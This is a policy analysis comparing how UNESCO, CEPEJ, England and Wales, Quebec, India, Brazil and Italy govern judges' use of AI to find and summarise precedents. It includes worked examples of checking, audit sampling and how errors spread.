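UNESCO's Guidelines for the Use of AI Systems in Courts and Tribunals consist of 15 principles and a set of recommendations for judicial organisations and individual judges, according to Digital Watch's *UNESCO launches AI guidelines for courts and tribunals* (2025). UNESCO scheduled the London launch for 4 December 2025, one of the two days of the Strasbourg meeting at which CEPEJ adopted its own guidelines.

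Published summaries of the UNESCO text describe broader rules than CEPEJ's. CADE's *UNESCO issues global guidelines on the use of artificial intelligence in courts* lists meaningful human oversight, transparency and auditability (the ability to examine later how a system worked) among the subjects covered. It also notes that the recommendations range from buying and designing a system to evaluating it in use.

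The advice closest to a judge's daily work in *UNESCO Sets Guidelines for AI Use in Courts*, a note by the Argentine law firm Marval, is to use AI to support legal reasoning, not replace it. UNESCO warns that language models combine words by probability and do not understand the legal meaning of a case. It also says no automated system should have a decisive influence on a ruling. A tool that leaves a precedent off a list can have that influence without anyone noticing. None of these accounts includes a rule as concrete as CEPEJ's requirement to compare each summary with its original.

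UNESCO usefully adds, according to Marval, that judicial authorities should periodically assess how their members use AI, to identify good practice and misuse. A court could use its logs to count how often judges open a judgment before they cite it. If judges cited 300 precedents that the tool had suggested and opened 210 of them, they relied on the tool's output for the other 90, unless they read those elsewhere. To protect judicial independence, the court should publish the figure for the whole court, not for each judge.

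UNESCO drafted the guidelines after a survey that drew more than 500 responses, according to ITU's *The Future of AI in the Judiciary*. The respondents came from 96 countries and included prosecutors as well as judges. About 44% used AI tools in their work, but only 9% had received training or guidance from their institution, and 73% wanted mandatory regulation, according to the United Nations Development Programme (UNDP). These figures are old, since DCAF's *Artificial intelligence and access to justice in fragile and conflict-affected situations* (2026) dates the survey to late 2023, about a year after ChatGPT's release.

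Sabra's *AI in Global Majority Judicial Systems* reports that 31% of respondents considered themselves highly knowledgeable about AI. Only 9% had any institutional training or guidance, so most of the 31% must have judged themselves knowledgeable without it. A court should therefore be wary of letting judges decide for themselves whether they understand a tool's limits well enough to check it.

### Legal force

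Most respondents wanted mandatory rules, but UNESCO produced what CADE describes as a reference point for national and local rules. The CEPEJ guidelines do not bind courts either, even where they use the word "shall". Schmidt, in *Does soft law matter*, explains that Council of Europe guidelines guide states in applying existing standards and do not create new ones. Representatives of the 46 member states, mostly from justice ministries, adopt CEPEJ's guidelines unanimously.

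Schmidt argues that the guidelines still have considerable influence. As secretary of the working group that prepares them, he has an interest in that conclusion, but he gives concrete examples. In *Xavier Lucas v. France* (2022), the European Court of Human Rights referred to CEPEJ's guidelines on electronic filing when it considered whether French courts had insisted on it too rigidly. A party who lost because a judge trusted a false summary could cite paragraphs 20 and 56 when complaining of an unfair trial. The outcome would be hard to predict, since the Court's only judgment on AI that Schmidt found concerned facial recognition.

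National authorities can also turn such guidance into their own rules. Paraguay's Supreme Court has adopted a regulation on AI in the courts with UNESCO's support, according to Digital Watch's *Paraguay introduces AI rules for courts with UNESCO support*. The regulation limits AI to a supporting role and requires disclosure when AI tools influence judicial processes. The consequences of a breach then depend on national procedure, as they did in Chubut.

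## Judicial rules in England and Wales, Quebec and India

England and Wales, Quebec and India have different rules, or draft rules, for judges who use a language model to summarise the precedents on a legal question. English guidance allows summaries but recommends against using AI for legal research. Quebec's four levels of court allow only descriptive summaries and searches within documents that the judge supplies. India's Supreme Court has proposed letting judges use AI to find and summarise precedents. All three hold the judge responsible for any mistake.

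### England and Wales

The Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Guidance for Judicial Office Holders* (8 October 2025) applies to judges and to their clerks and assistants. It lists summarising large bodies of text as a potentially useful task, provided the judge takes care that the summary is accurate, but lists legal research and legal analysis as "not recommended". A request to summarise the precedents on a question can involve all three, because the model may have to choose the cases, condense them and work out what they establish together. A judge who uploads ten judgments she found herself is asking mainly for a summary, whereas one who enters only the legal question is asking for research.

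The guidance makes this distinction because public chatbots do not answer from authoritative databases, and their answers often draw heavily on American and historic legal material. AI can remind a judge of something she would recognise as correct, but it is "a poor way of conducting research to find new information you cannot verify". Even when she recognises the material, she should check it against a maintained legal source.

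All judges have a secure version of Microsoft Copilot, and the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's web page *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* confirms that the guidance applies to this version. On 9 October 2026 the judiciary added its *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026), which sets out how courts should adopt and supervise AI tools. Rose (2026) reports in *Judiciary to take "cautious but positive" approach to AI use* that judges may use only approved tools, which must keep data in the UK, protect it to business standards and have web access disabled.

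Disabling web access protects confidential files but limits what a tool can do with precedents. Unless someone connects it to a case-law database, the model has only its training data and the documents the judge provides. Its account of the current law may therefore omit rulings issued after its training ended, with no sign that it is out of date. A part-time judge told the legal commentator Joshua Rozenberg that the judges' Copilot is worse at finding sources of law than the big commercial models (Rozenberg, *Judging AI*). The restriction makes the approved tool better suited to summarising judgments a judge already has than to finding new ones. The guidance draws roughly the same distinction.

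Under the position statement, the responsible judge must ensure that every AI output used in judicial work is "reviewed, verified and approved", and she remains fully accountable for it. The statement does not specify which documents she must read to do this. Under the 2025 guidance, she must check the accuracy of any information before relying on it, and she "must always read the underlying documents". It is unclear whether these documents include precedents, because the next sentence of the guidance is about evidence. If they do, a judge who uploads ten judgments still has to read all ten, and using the summaries may take more time than it saves.

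The guidance also warns that AI output may be incomplete, but it requires judges to check only accuracy. A judge could comply by confirming every sentence of a summary, without looking for cases that the summary leaves out. The guidance lists parties citing different bodies of case law on the same issue as a sign that someone used AI to prepare a filing. This sign would also help the judge spot omissions, because when two lists of cases barely overlap, at least one is probably missing something, and she has good reason to run her own search.

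#### The pilots

The judiciary tested AI for tasks including summarising, transcribing, redacting, building chronologies and analysing documents. According to Rose, the pilots also examined how reliable the output was and how much human checking it needed. Those results could help a judge decide how far to trust a summary, but the judiciary does not appear to have published them. The position statement mentions only that lessons from the pilots shaped it. An HMCTS (2026) infographic lists "case summarisation" and "AI search" among the uses the court service is exploring, but these terms may refer to case files rather than precedents.

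The Nuffield Foundation's *AI and justice* (2026) found that the justice system is deploying AI faster than anyone is producing independent evidence of its effects. It also noted that judges' informal use of AI falls outside any pilot.

A steering group chaired by the lead judge for AI must assess each new product or use before it goes ahead, according to Scottish Legal News' *England*. The group considers legal, ethical, operational, security and data protection issues. It could refuse to approve a summariser that often omits conditions, but it oversees tools, and nobody is responsible for finding out whether a judge checked a particular summary.

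Immigration judges have official approval to use Copilot on case files to outline a case, summarise the bundle of evidence and list the disputed issues, but they are instructed not to use it for analysis. They can also have it compare a decision with summaries of the evidence and submissions and point out anything the decision fails to address. That could reveal a precedent that a party cited and the judge overlooked, but not one that neither party had found. Judges may have to check Copilot's output under pressure. Eastern Eye's *Experts raise concerns over AI use in immigration tribunals* reports a backlog of 104,400 asylum appeals and a two-week limit for delivering decisions after a hearing.

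### Birss's test and unfamiliar law

Sir Colin Birss, who issued the position statement as lead judge for AI, becomes Master of the Rolls, the head of civil justice, in November 2026. In 2023 he disclosed that he had used ChatGPT, which he called "jolly useful", to write part of a judgment. He took full personal responsibility for the text. According to the legal news site Legal Cheek, he explained that ChatGPT did a task he was about to do himself, and that he "knew the answer and could recognise an answer as being acceptable".

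Birss's test, that the judge must be able to recognise a good answer, is sensible, and the 2025 guidance includes a version of it in its advice on material a judge would recognise. A judge facing unfamiliar law cannot meet it. She can tell that a paragraph sounds like law, but the Polish examiners also thought the models' judgments sounded like law before they found serious errors in them. To recognise a good answer, she must first find and read the leading cases, and by then ChatGPT can save her only the work of writing the paragraph. The test therefore limits judges to using the tool on law they already know, where it saves the least research, although they would most like help with unfamiliar law.

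A judge who knows the law well can still miss an error, because she is checking the answer against her memory. Suppose a judge studied *Carpenter* closely in 2025, and in July 2026 a chatbot tells her that the status of a few hours of phone location data is still an open question. She accepts this because it was correct when she learned it, but the Supreme Court decided *Chatrie* in June 2026. She might also accept a summary that omits the seven-day period in *Carpenter* if she has forgotten it. Even a specialist should therefore run the decisive cases through a citator and reread the passages that state the rule.

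Birss now also uses AI after he has done the legal work. In a 2026 lecture reported by Rozenberg, he described asking Copilot to find internal inconsistencies in a finished judgment. He does not always agree with its suggestions, but he has clarified some wording in response. Errors do less harm at this stage. A missed inconsistency leaves the judgment no worse than before, and Birss can reject a false one because he wrote the reasoning. His other examples of current use were anonymising judgments, transcription and administrative work, none of which involves finding or summarising precedents.

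### Quebec

In March 2026 the newspaper *La Presse* reported that a Quebec judge's decision cited case law that did not exist, which raised the possibility that the judge had used generative AI. Global News's account reports no confirmation of this, but says the episode added urgency to work on rules for judges. The chief justices of the Court of Appeal, the Superior Court, the Court of Québec and the municipal courts signed joint guidelines on 31 August and published them on 4 September.

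Judges may not use generative AI as a source of legal authority or reasoning. They may use it to find information in a closed source, meaning documents that the judge has given the tool. A judge could therefore give the tool ten rulings on damp flats and ask where each one discusses written notice, but could not ask a chatbot which rulings apply and rely on its list.

Summaries are harder to classify. Vernier (2026), in *« Juger est un acte exclusivement humain »*, explains that the guidelines allow a "strictly descriptive" summary of testimony or a document. Under the guidelines, AI may help with descriptive selection, which reports who said what and in what order, but not with normative selection, which decides what is relevant or credible.

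A descriptive summary of *Carpenter* would report that the majority required a warrant in general, that its footnote referred to seven days of records, and that Justice Alito's dissent compared the order to a subpoena. The judge would then work out the holding herself. This would make it much harder to mistake a dissent for the Court's ruling. But no summary can report everything that every judge wrote, and leaving out the footnote to save space in effect treats the seven days as irrelevant. The distinction works well for finding a passage but poorly for condensing a judgment, and the European Commission's line between search and interpretation has the same problem.

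Quebec's courts have no approved tool to offer judges, and the Court of Québec's *Judges' Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* gives this as a particular reason for its guidelines. A judge who uses a consumer product must ensure that its maker cannot train on what she enters. She must not give it draft judgments or notes on a case, and must watch for instructions hidden in a party's documents to influence the software.

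The checking rule is more concrete than the English one. The judge must independently verify all generated content against her notes, the recording or the source document. She is responsible for the accuracy of every reference and quotation, and "no error can be attributed to the tool used". When in doubt, she should not use AI. The guidelines come with eight optional self-assessment steps. In the last, she considers whether she could explain the use to a colleague, or see it disclosed, without harm to public confidence.

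The restriction to closed sources makes this check more manageable. If the judge has chosen ten rulings for the tool to summarise, it can miss a passage in them, but she can find that passage by reading the rulings. She does not rely on the tool to search for cases, so it cannot cause her to miss an eleventh ruling. Her own search may still be incomplete, but under the rule that risk is the same as it was before AI.

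Some Quebec judges now have a second set of rules. On 20 October 2026, the Canadian Judicial Council published new guidelines for federally appointed judges, including those of Quebec's Superior Court and Court of Appeal. According to Droit-inc's *IA : le Conseil canadien de la magistrature trace la ligne rouge* (2026), the guidelines permit AI summaries that the judge then verifies. They classify identifying ranges for sentences or damages as high-risk but allow it with independent verification. Finding a range of damages is partly a case-law task, because someone has to collect earlier awards and decide which are comparable. A Superior Court judge who had AI do this might comply with the national guidelines but breach the provincial ones, unless she supplied the decisions and used the tool only to locate the amounts.

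### India

Indian courts and tribunals have issued several rulings that cited invented precedents. A tax tribunal in Bengaluru withdrew an order in February 2025 because it cited cases that did not exist. A month later, the Karnataka High Court called for action against a civil judge whose order cited non-existent judgments, according to Mint's *what do the Supreme Court's draft AI rules mean*. In 2026 the Supreme Court set aside a company law tribunal's ruling that relied on fake precedents, according to NDTV's *Justice In The Time Of AI*. These examples all involve invented cases, so they provide little evidence of how often Indian judges rely on a summary that omits a condition.

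Two Indian High Courts made their own policies before there was a national one. Kerala's, issued in July 2025 for the state's district courts, bars judges from using AI to reach findings or judgments. It allows approved tools for limited purposes and requires judges to verify the results, including any citations. Courts must also record each use, including which tool was used and how a person verified its output. Gujarat's High Court issued its policy in 2026.

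On 3 June 2026 the AI committee of India's Supreme Court published draft regulations for all courts and tribunals in the country. The committee first invited comments until 20 June, but NDTV gives a later deadline of 15 July. No final version appears to have followed.

The draft is the most permissive of the three sets of rules on research. It allows AI to be used for legal research, retrieving precedents and verifying citations. Financial Express' *Supreme Court's AI framework explained* adds that AI may also summarise judgments. A judge could therefore ask one tool to find the rulings on damp flats, summarise them and check the citations. All output would be advisory and subject to human review. But if the same software both finds and checks the cases, the checking is less independent than it would appear from the number of steps.

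Regulation 20 forbids judges from using AI to reach an outcome. Rediff's *SC releases draft regulations on use of AI in courts* (2026) quotes a rule that no finding of fact or law may rest "solely on the basis of AI-generated information". As in the GDPR, the word "solely" leaves a gap. A judge who reads an AI summary and one paragraph of a party's brief has not relied solely on AI, even if the summary settled the legal question. The draft also requires a "Human-in-the-Loop", meaning that a judge keeps the final say, but a judge can have the final say after reading only the summary.

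The draft also bars courts from using opaque AI systems in matters affecting legal rights or personal liberty, according to Mint. Nearly every case affects somebody's legal rights, so this rule, like CEPEJ's recommendation on transparent models, could exclude today's large language models and prohibit much of what the draft otherwise permits. The Supreme Court presumably did not intend that, so the final text should define "opaque". It could, for example, require a tool to show its sources and search results, which a judge can inspect without understanding the model.

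Judges and court staff could not defend a wrong decision by blaming the software. Litigants harmed by its improper use could file a grievance. Courts would have to tell the parties when AI materially assisted in their case, but it is unclear whether a summary of precedents would count as material assistance. It should count at least when the parties dispute what those precedents mean, because disclosure would let them check the summary against the judgments.

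The draft sets out a much larger oversight structure than the English position statement. The Supreme Court and the High Courts would each have an AI committee. A permanent, full-time body would make policy, with subcommittees for judicial matters, technology, infrastructure and finance, case and data management, and cybersecurity. Its members would include Supreme Court judges, High Court chief justices, a senior civil servant and outside experts. These bodies could test research tools on a larger scale than any single court could manage. But each court could adopt all or part of the regulations on its own date, so neighbouring courts might check AI research differently for years.

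### Five requests to a case-law tool

The table applies the rules to a judge hearing a dispute over rent withheld because of damp. Several entries are interpretations, because none of the rules was written for these exact requests.

| Request | England and Wales | Quebec | India (draft) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Find the leading cases on withholding rent. | Not recommended as research, unless she can verify the results | No, if she would rely on the tool as her source of authority | Yes |
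| Summarise these ten judgments. | Yes, with a check for accuracy | Only if the summary is strictly descriptive | Yes, subject to human review |
| Show where each judgment discusses written notice. | Probably yes, with the same check | Yes, if she returns to the source | Yes, subject to human review |
| State the rule that follows from the ten judgments. | Not recommended as legal analysis | No | Possibly as research, but she must decide the point herself |
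| List relevant cases that my draft ruling misses. | Not recommended as research, unless she can verify the results | No, because she may not upload the draft | Probably yes |

The last request is the most awkward for restrictive rules, because it could reveal the missing precedent that human reviewers are least likely to notice. A Quebec judge could perhaps avoid uploading the draft by typing in only the legal question, but she would then be using AI to look for authority. The guidelines could allow this as a second search after her own, if she opens every new case before citing it. She would lose little if the tool found nothing, provided she did not treat the empty result as proof that her list was complete.

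### Permission with verification, or restriction

Supporters of permission can point out that some judges already use AI. The Superior Court of Québec's *Artificial Intelligence Pilot Project* (2026) reports that by 2024 several of the court's judges were using generative AI personally, without institutional oversight. The court started a supervised pilot so that this use would not continue to develop without structure. A court that offers a secure tool and training can at least learn which tasks judges use AI for and warn them about known faults. Judges who have permission also have less reason to hide a mistake from colleagues.

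Allowing judges to use AI may also save time. Sir Geoffrey Vos, the outgoing Master of the Rolls, argued in the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Speech by the Master of the Rolls* (2026) that AI will speed up judicial work and deliver justice at a more proportionate cost. Delay also harms people waiting in a backlog of more than 100,000 asylum appeals, and a court that refuses every imperfect tool should consider that harm.

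The weakness of permitting AI summaries is that nobody observes whether judges verify them. One English judge given summaries of ten precedents might open the decisive judgments and search again, while another might only read the summaries and sign. Both could describe the output as reviewed, verified and approved, and their rulings might look the same. The 2025 guidance does not generally oblige judges to describe their research, so the parties may never learn that the judge used a summary. Personal accountability gives judges a reason to be careful, but it does not show them what they have missed, and it helps only after someone finds the error.

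Kerala's requirement to record each use of an AI tool is a partial remedy for unverified summaries. A judge who has to write down how she verified a summary will find it harder to skip that step without noticing, and an auditor can examine the record later. But she could write "checked against the judgment" without having checked, so an automatic log of her searches and the judgments she opened would be better evidence.

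The same weakness is an argument for restriction, because a court that cannot observe whether judges verify AI output should limit AI to tasks where verification is easy. For example, a judge can easily check a passage that AI finds in a judgment she already has, because she can click through and read it. Quebec's closed-source rule is consistent with experiments in which links to evidence helped reviewers more than free-form explanations did. The rule also keeps judges practised at searching for law themselves, a skill they need to notice when a tool's list seems incomplete.

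Restricting judges' use of AI does not keep AI errors out of court, because the parties use AI too. Marie-Anne Paquette, chief justice of Quebec's Superior Court, has described a growing burden on judges and researchers, who may now have to verify every authority cited in a filing. Vernier (2026) reports in *L'IA et les tribunaux* that she called a fabricated citation more insidious than a weak argument because it looks legitimate. Judges therefore need to know how these tools fail, whether or not they are allowed to use them.

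Dmitry Shniger, a Toronto lawyer, agrees with the substance of the Quebec guidelines but criticises them for listing what judges should avoid without explaining how to use the tools safely. He proposes compulsory training before a judge uses a tool (Vernier, 2026, *Des balises IA qui disent surtout quoi ne pas faire*). He also thinks that limiting AI to descriptive summaries wastes its ability to spot inconsistencies, a use that Birss called "remarkably effective" on his own judgments.

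The more serious objection is that bans may drive use out of sight. The intern in Judge Neals's chambers broke two policies and told nobody. Whether a ban still does more good than harm depends on how many people obey it and how carefully the others check. Suppose, with invented figures, that 60 of a court's 100 judges would use a case-law summariser if they were allowed to, and that 70% of them would verify its output properly. That leaves

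60 × 0.30 = 18 judges relying on unchecked summaries.

Under a ban, judges who carry on using AI have no approved tool or training, and perhaps only 40% of them check the summaries. If 15 carry on, 15 × 0.60 = 9 rely on unchecked summaries, half as many as without the ban. If 40 carry on, 24 do, which is more than without the ban. The two policies are equal when 30 carry on. On these figures, a ban reduces unchecked use only if it stops more than half of the judges who would otherwise have used the tool. It also takes the tool away from the 42 who would have checked properly.

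No court appears to have measured these shares. A survey that names its respondents would probably miss some of the judges who break the rules, but an anonymous one, repeated before and after a rule changes, would give at least a rough answer. A court that permits only a weak tool can also lead judges to use other tools in secret. For example, an English judge who finds that the approved Copilot cannot locate the law may be tempted to try a commercial chatbot at home.

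## Systems built by or for courts in Brazil and Italy

A court that supplies its own case-law tool can choose the sources, write the instructions and keep a copy of every output, which it can't do when a judge uses a commercial chatbot at home. But a shared tool also gives many judges the same summaries, so they may all make the same mistake. Burgos (2026), in *Inteligência artificial generativa e a redação de ementas no Supremo Tribunal Federal*, cites research by Brazil's National Council of Justice, which oversees the country's courts, showing that 66% of them had AI projects in development. In Italy, the PRODIGIT project was using language models to summarise tax rulings by 2023.

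### MARIA at Brazil's Supreme Court

Brazil's Federal Supreme Court launched MARIA on 16 December 2024. Luís Roberto Barroso, then the court's president, described it as the court's first generative AI tool, according to Correio da Manhã's *MARIA* (2024). MARIA drafts reports on the history of some appeals and retrieves precedents for *reclamações*, actions complaining that another court or authority has disobeyed a Supreme Court ruling. It also produces headnotes, which are its most important output for later judges.

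A headnote (*ementa*) is the official summary that the court approves and publishes with a ruling. Brazilian lawyers often cite it instead of the ruling, which in the Supreme Court can run to hundreds of pages. The headnote may include a thesis, which states the rule in general terms for use in other cases, so a mistake in the headnote can reach every court in the country.

Burgos interviewed the official responsible for MARIA in October 2025. The tool sends the reporting justice's opinion to Google's Gemini model with the same fixed instructions for every justice and type of case. It does not read the separate report that sets out the history of the case. The developers made the draft headnotes long because reviewers can delete surplus text more easily than they can add what is missing. The justice and chambers staff must then check and adjust the draft.

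The reviewers are well placed to catch errors. They wrote the opinion or work for the justice who did, so they should know which conditions matter, and they see the draft before anyone relies on it. A trial judge who reads a summary of someone else's ruling has neither advantage. But the court does not appear to have published how many errors these reviewers catch. The official told Burgos that his team tracks response times, failed outputs and the quality of the text, but has no measure of whether the headnotes are legally adequate. The team adjusts the instructions when chambers report a fault.

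Burgos took 17 constitutional rulings published in late 2024, whose headnotes people had written before MARIA's launch, and had MARIA write new headnotes from the same opinions. He graded both sets himself against the opinions on ten criteria, leaving MARIA's drafts unedited. The table gives the number of headnotes he graded "adequate" on five of the criteria and overall.

| Criterion | Written by people (of 17) | Drafted by MARIA (of 17) |
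|---|---|---|
| States the outcome correctly | 13 | 14 |
| Identifies the question and the reasons | 11 | 12 |
| Contains no invented facts | 17 | 16 |
| Adds no thesis of its own | 16 | 7 |
| Is clear and concise | 13 | 3 |
| Overall grade | 9 | 2 |

Burgos concludes that MARIA is roughly as faithful to the opinions as people are, and that its faults are mainly in layout and style. His grades can also be read less favourably, because eight of MARIA's 17 drafts received the lowest grade for their reasons, for invented facts or for the thesis, compared with one of the human-written headnotes. Five of the eight received it only for the thesis, which a reviewer can delete or replace, but only if she notices the error.

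Some of these errors would be easy to miss. One opinion held that a state law may not loosen federal standards for environmental licences. MARIA's thesis left out the restriction to state law, so a reader could think that Congress may not simplify licensing either. In another case, the tool presented a passage from the federal attorney general's office as the court's own reasoning, when the justice had only quoted it in support. MARIA also processed one opinion twice because it decided two related cases, and one of the resulting headnotes left out two relevant precedents that the other included.

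The human headnotes had faults too. For one ruling, the chambers had reused the headnote of a related case and left out the second legal question, while MARIA covered both. Burgos observes that people mostly leave things out of headnotes, while MARIA mostly adds too much.

MARIA wrote its own thesis in ten of the 17 cases, and Burgos considered five of those theses satisfactory. Even an accurate thesis can cause problems, because if the chambers accept it, the court publishes a general rule that the justice had not spelled out in the opinion, and lower courts may start to apply it.

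The test is limited because Burgos graded alone, knew which headnotes came from MARIA and refined his criteria as he went. He found invented facts in only one of the 17 drafts, which gave false dates for several precedents, but the true rate could be as high as 25% (at 95% confidence). The court could run a much better test with its own records. Comparing MARIA's drafts with the published headnotes would show what reviewers corrected, and having experts check a sample of the published headnotes would show what the reviewers missed.

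### Grouping and drafting at the Superior Court of Justice

Brazil's Superior Court of Justice is the final court for most questions of federal statute law, and many of its appeals raise the same question. Its Athos system groups appeals with similar texts, which helps the court choose a few representative cases and apply the ruling to the rest. STJ Logos, a generative tool the court introduced in February 2025, drafts case reports and helps staff analyse whether an appeal is admissible. FGV's *Inteligência Artificial* (2025) reports on researchers' visits to this court and several others to study their AI systems, but it came out before Logos. Nobody appears to have published a test of Logos like Burgos's test of MARIA.

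A tool can group cases wrongly without stating anything false. Suppose Athos puts 400 appeals about bank charges in one group, but 12 of the contracts contain a clause that changes the answer. A judge who carefully reads the representative appeals will not see the clause. The lawyers in those 12 cases can argue that theirs are different, but the court would be relying on them to catch the error. The court could also check a random sample of appeals from each group for facts that would change the result. Staff who read only a draft report by Logos might still miss the clause, because the report could leave it out.

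### Resolution 615

CNJ's *Resolução nº 615, de 11 de março de 2025* (2025) sets the rules for AI in Brazil's courts and took effect in July 2025. It bans a few uses, including systems whose results nobody can revise and systems that rank people by their social behaviour to judge the merits of their claims. It divides other listed uses into high and low risk.

| Task | Risk | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
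| Summarise documents, or classify and group cases | Low | A responsible person supervises |
| Find relevant precedents of special authority, or patterns in past decisions | Low | The tool does not replace human assessment |
| Draft supporting text for a ruling | Low | The judge gives the instructions and settles the final version |
| Prepare for a high-risk task | Low | None specified |
| Reach a conclusion on how a law or precedent applies to particular facts | High | Impact assessment, regular audits and continuous monitoring |

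Most of what MARIA, Athos and Logos do therefore appears to be low-risk. The category for preparatory work is broad and could include a tool that selects and summarises precedents for a judge, even if she then adopts its interpretation of them. Under the European Commission's draft guidelines, however, such a tool would be high-risk if it materially influenced the ruling.

The CNJ requires the judge to guide, interpret, verify and review what a generative tool produces, and holds her fully responsible for the decision. The more useful provision, Article 32, requires systems to let users examine the generated content in detail, along with the data behind it. For a summary, that should mean access to the full judgment. The resolution does not specify when the judge has to use this access.

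Courts must assess the impact of high-risk systems before and during use and publish the conclusions, while low-risk systems need only periodic monitoring and review. Article 39 also requires courts to publish the performance and risk of error of any AI system they use. The bar association, prosecutors and public defenders have access to audit and monitoring reports, so people outside the court can ask what the auditors counted. Courts must report "adverse events" to a national committee within 72 hours of identifying them. The definition covers harm to the system's operation, data security or services, so a court might not think to report a headnote that omitted a condition.

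A judge may choose whether to mention in a ruling that generative AI helped to write it, but the court's internal system must record the use automatically either way. The council wants this record for statistics, monitoring and audits, but a losing party may never learn that it exists.

The resolution may not bind the Supreme Court, which held in 2005 that the council has no authority over it, so the council probably could not enforce the resolution there. Burgos still uses the resolution as the standard for reviewing MARIA's drafts, and it is a sensible one.

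### PRODIGIT in Italy's tax courts

Italy's tax courts received about 146,000 new complaints in 2022. Many of their judges are lawyers or accountants who sit part-time and are paid for each case they decide, according to *Legal Summarisation through LLMs* (Dal Pont, Galli and colleagues, 2023). The tax judiciary's governing council ran the PRODIGIT project with the Ministry of the Economy and Finance to help these judges, and tax lawyers, find and understand earlier rulings.

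The team started with about 1,500 rulings from 2021 to 2023 on registration tax, which people pay when they record a deed such as a house sale. Each ruling has a standard structure: an introduction, the history of the case, the court's reasons and the outcome. From this text the team tried to produce a summary, a list of the legal issues, the "decision-making criteria" that the court applied, and keywords. Dal Pont and colleagues illustrate the work with a 2022 ruling from Sicily, which breaks down roughly as follows:

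- **Facts:** Buyers claimed the tax relief for a first home although they already owned a property, which an expert report had found unsuitable for living in.
- **Issue:** Does owning an unsuitable property rule out the relief?
- **Criterion:** The tax office may refuse the relief only to people who own a home they could actually live in.

A summary stating that buyers may claim the relief even if they own another home would drop the condition that decided the case.

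The researchers tried two methods. Extractive summarising copies the most important sentences from the ruling, so it adds nothing false and lets a reader jump to each sentence in its context, but it can leave out a sentence that states a condition. Abstractive summarising, which GPT-4 did in this project, writes new text and can invent things. High courts often state their principles in short, separate sentences that software can extract. The tax rulings had long sentences that mixed several issues, which made abstractive summarising more attractive despite the risk.

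Tax judges and lawyers then assessed the results in surveys, and the team reported that those from GPT-4 were satisfactory. This was encouraging in 2023 but is now mainly of historical interest, because the model is several generations old. Expert approval also cannot replace a count of the conditions that were left out.

Dal Pont and colleagues intended the summaries only to help readers decide which rulings to open. This is the safest use, though a judge paid per case has a financial reason to read only the summary. The team was building a prototype and planned to open it to the public. There appears to be no public evaluation of how judges have since used the service or what errors they found in it.

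### How one mistake spreads

Suppose that 300 judges each have a case to which the Sicilian ruling is relevant, and that the suitability of the other home decides 60 of those cases. If every judge reads the ruling for herself and has an 8% chance of overlooking the condition, the expected number of wrong rulings is

60 × 0.08 = 4.8.

Now suppose that all 300 rely on one shared summary, which has an 8% chance of omitting the condition. If the summary omits it, 60 rulings will be wrong as a result; otherwise, none will. The average is again 4.8.

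A shared summary that is as accurate as a judge's own reading is no worse on average, but its errors are harder to see. When five judges out of 60 misread a ruling, the other 55 contradict them, and an appeal court will notice the conflict. When all 60 rely on the same faulty summary, their rulings agree and begin to look like settled law. A tool that later searches for the trend in the case law will find 60 decisions supporting the mistake.

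Sharing also makes a correction much more valuable. If one of the first ten judges opens the original ruling, notices the omission and gets the summary corrected at once, only about two of the 60 rulings will be wrong. Had she been working alone, she would have protected only her own case. If each user has a 5% chance of noticing and reporting the fault, the chance that at least one of the first 50 does so is

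1 − 0.95^50 = 92%.

If most of them assume somebody else has checked, and the chance per user falls to 1%, the result is only 39%. A court should therefore put a button for reporting errors next to every summary and name the person who must respond. It also needs to know who has opened a faulty summary, so that it can warn judges who have not yet ruled. Published headnotes are harder to correct because lawyers may have copied them into briefs and private databases.

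### What an institutional audit can establish

A court does not have to wait for users to report errors. It can have experts compare a random sample of summaries with the original judgments. If 5% of all summaries contained a material error, the chance of drawing 59 at random and finding no errors would be

0.95^59 = 4.85%.

If a court's auditors find no errors in 59 randomly chosen summaries, the court can say with 95% confidence that the error rate is below 5%. If they find one, the upper limit rises to about 8%. The court would need a much larger sample to show that the rate is well below 5%.

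| Claim, at 95% confidence | Error-free summaries needed | Expert time at 30 minutes each |
|---|---|---|
| Error rate below 5% | 59 | 30 hours |
| Error rate below 1% | 299 | 150 hours |
| Error rate below 0.1% | 2,995 | 1,500 hours |

The calculation assumes the auditors catch every error. If they catch 60%, finding no errors in a sample of 59 shows only that the error rate is below about 8%. Two experts should therefore read each judgment independently and write down its conditions before they see the summary.

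An audit of this size can find no errors and still miss the worst ones. In a database of 20,000 summaries, an error rate just under 5% would mean almost 1,000 faulty summaries. If ten summaries reversed the outcome of a case, a random sample of 59 would have a 97% chance of including none of them. A court can partly address this by checking every summary of a binding or frequently cited ruling and sampling only the rest. Summaries that judges open often deserve more attention than those they rarely use.

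The sample also reveals nothing about cases missing from the search results, which need a separate test of recall.

An audit also stops supporting claims about new summaries once the supplier replaces the model or the court rewrites the instructions, though it still applies to summaries already stored. Burgos reports that the team behind MARIA constantly updates its instructions, so his grades for drafts from October 2025 may not fit those the tool writes today. Resolution 615 requires Brazilian courts to display the name and version of each model in use, so users can at least see when a model has changed. A court could keep a fixed set of difficult judgments, with the conditions of each holding already listed, and run the tool on them after every change. It would still need a fresh random sample, because developers may tune the instructions until the tool summarises the fixed set correctly.

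### Central editing and each judge's own reading

Italy was editing precedents centrally long before language models existed. The Ufficio Massimario, an office of its Supreme Court, employs highly qualified judges who choose the important decisions and write "maxims", short statements of the principle in each. Lawyers often treat the maxims as authoritative. According to Dal Pont and colleagues, lawyers also argue about how accurately the maxims capture the reasoning behind a decision. PRODIGIT's designers left the maxims to the office, but suggested that the criteria their software extracted could help it.

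Central editors have the time and expertise that a busy tax judge lacks, and one correction by them reaches everybody. But choosing how to word a rule is itself a legal judgment. If the editors decide that the condition about an unsuitable home was incidental to the Sicilian ruling, and every tax judge works from their summary, they have in effect decided future cases without hearing the parties. Ramos's *Resolução n. 615/2025 do Conselho Nacional de Justiça sobre inteligência artificial* examines a related concern in Brazil, how the council's resolutions influence judges' convictions and therefore the content of their decisions.

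It also matters who employs the editors. Italy's Ministry of the Economy and Finance, which took part in PRODIGIT, also supervises the tax agency, a party to many of the cases. There is no sign that the ministry influenced any summary, but the judiciary should still control the instructions and corrections, because a small change in wording could favour the tax agency in thousands of disputes.

Editors could reasonably correct errors that a passage in the judgment clearly shows to be wrong, such as a reversed outcome, a missing condition or an argument attributed to the wrong person. Where judges disagree about how far a holding extends, the summary should quote the disputed passage and give both readings. A judge whose case depends on that passage then has to read the ruling and decide for herself. If she rejects the editors' wording, she should be able to say so in her reasons, and the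 editors should add her ruling to the entry so that the next judge can see the disagreement.
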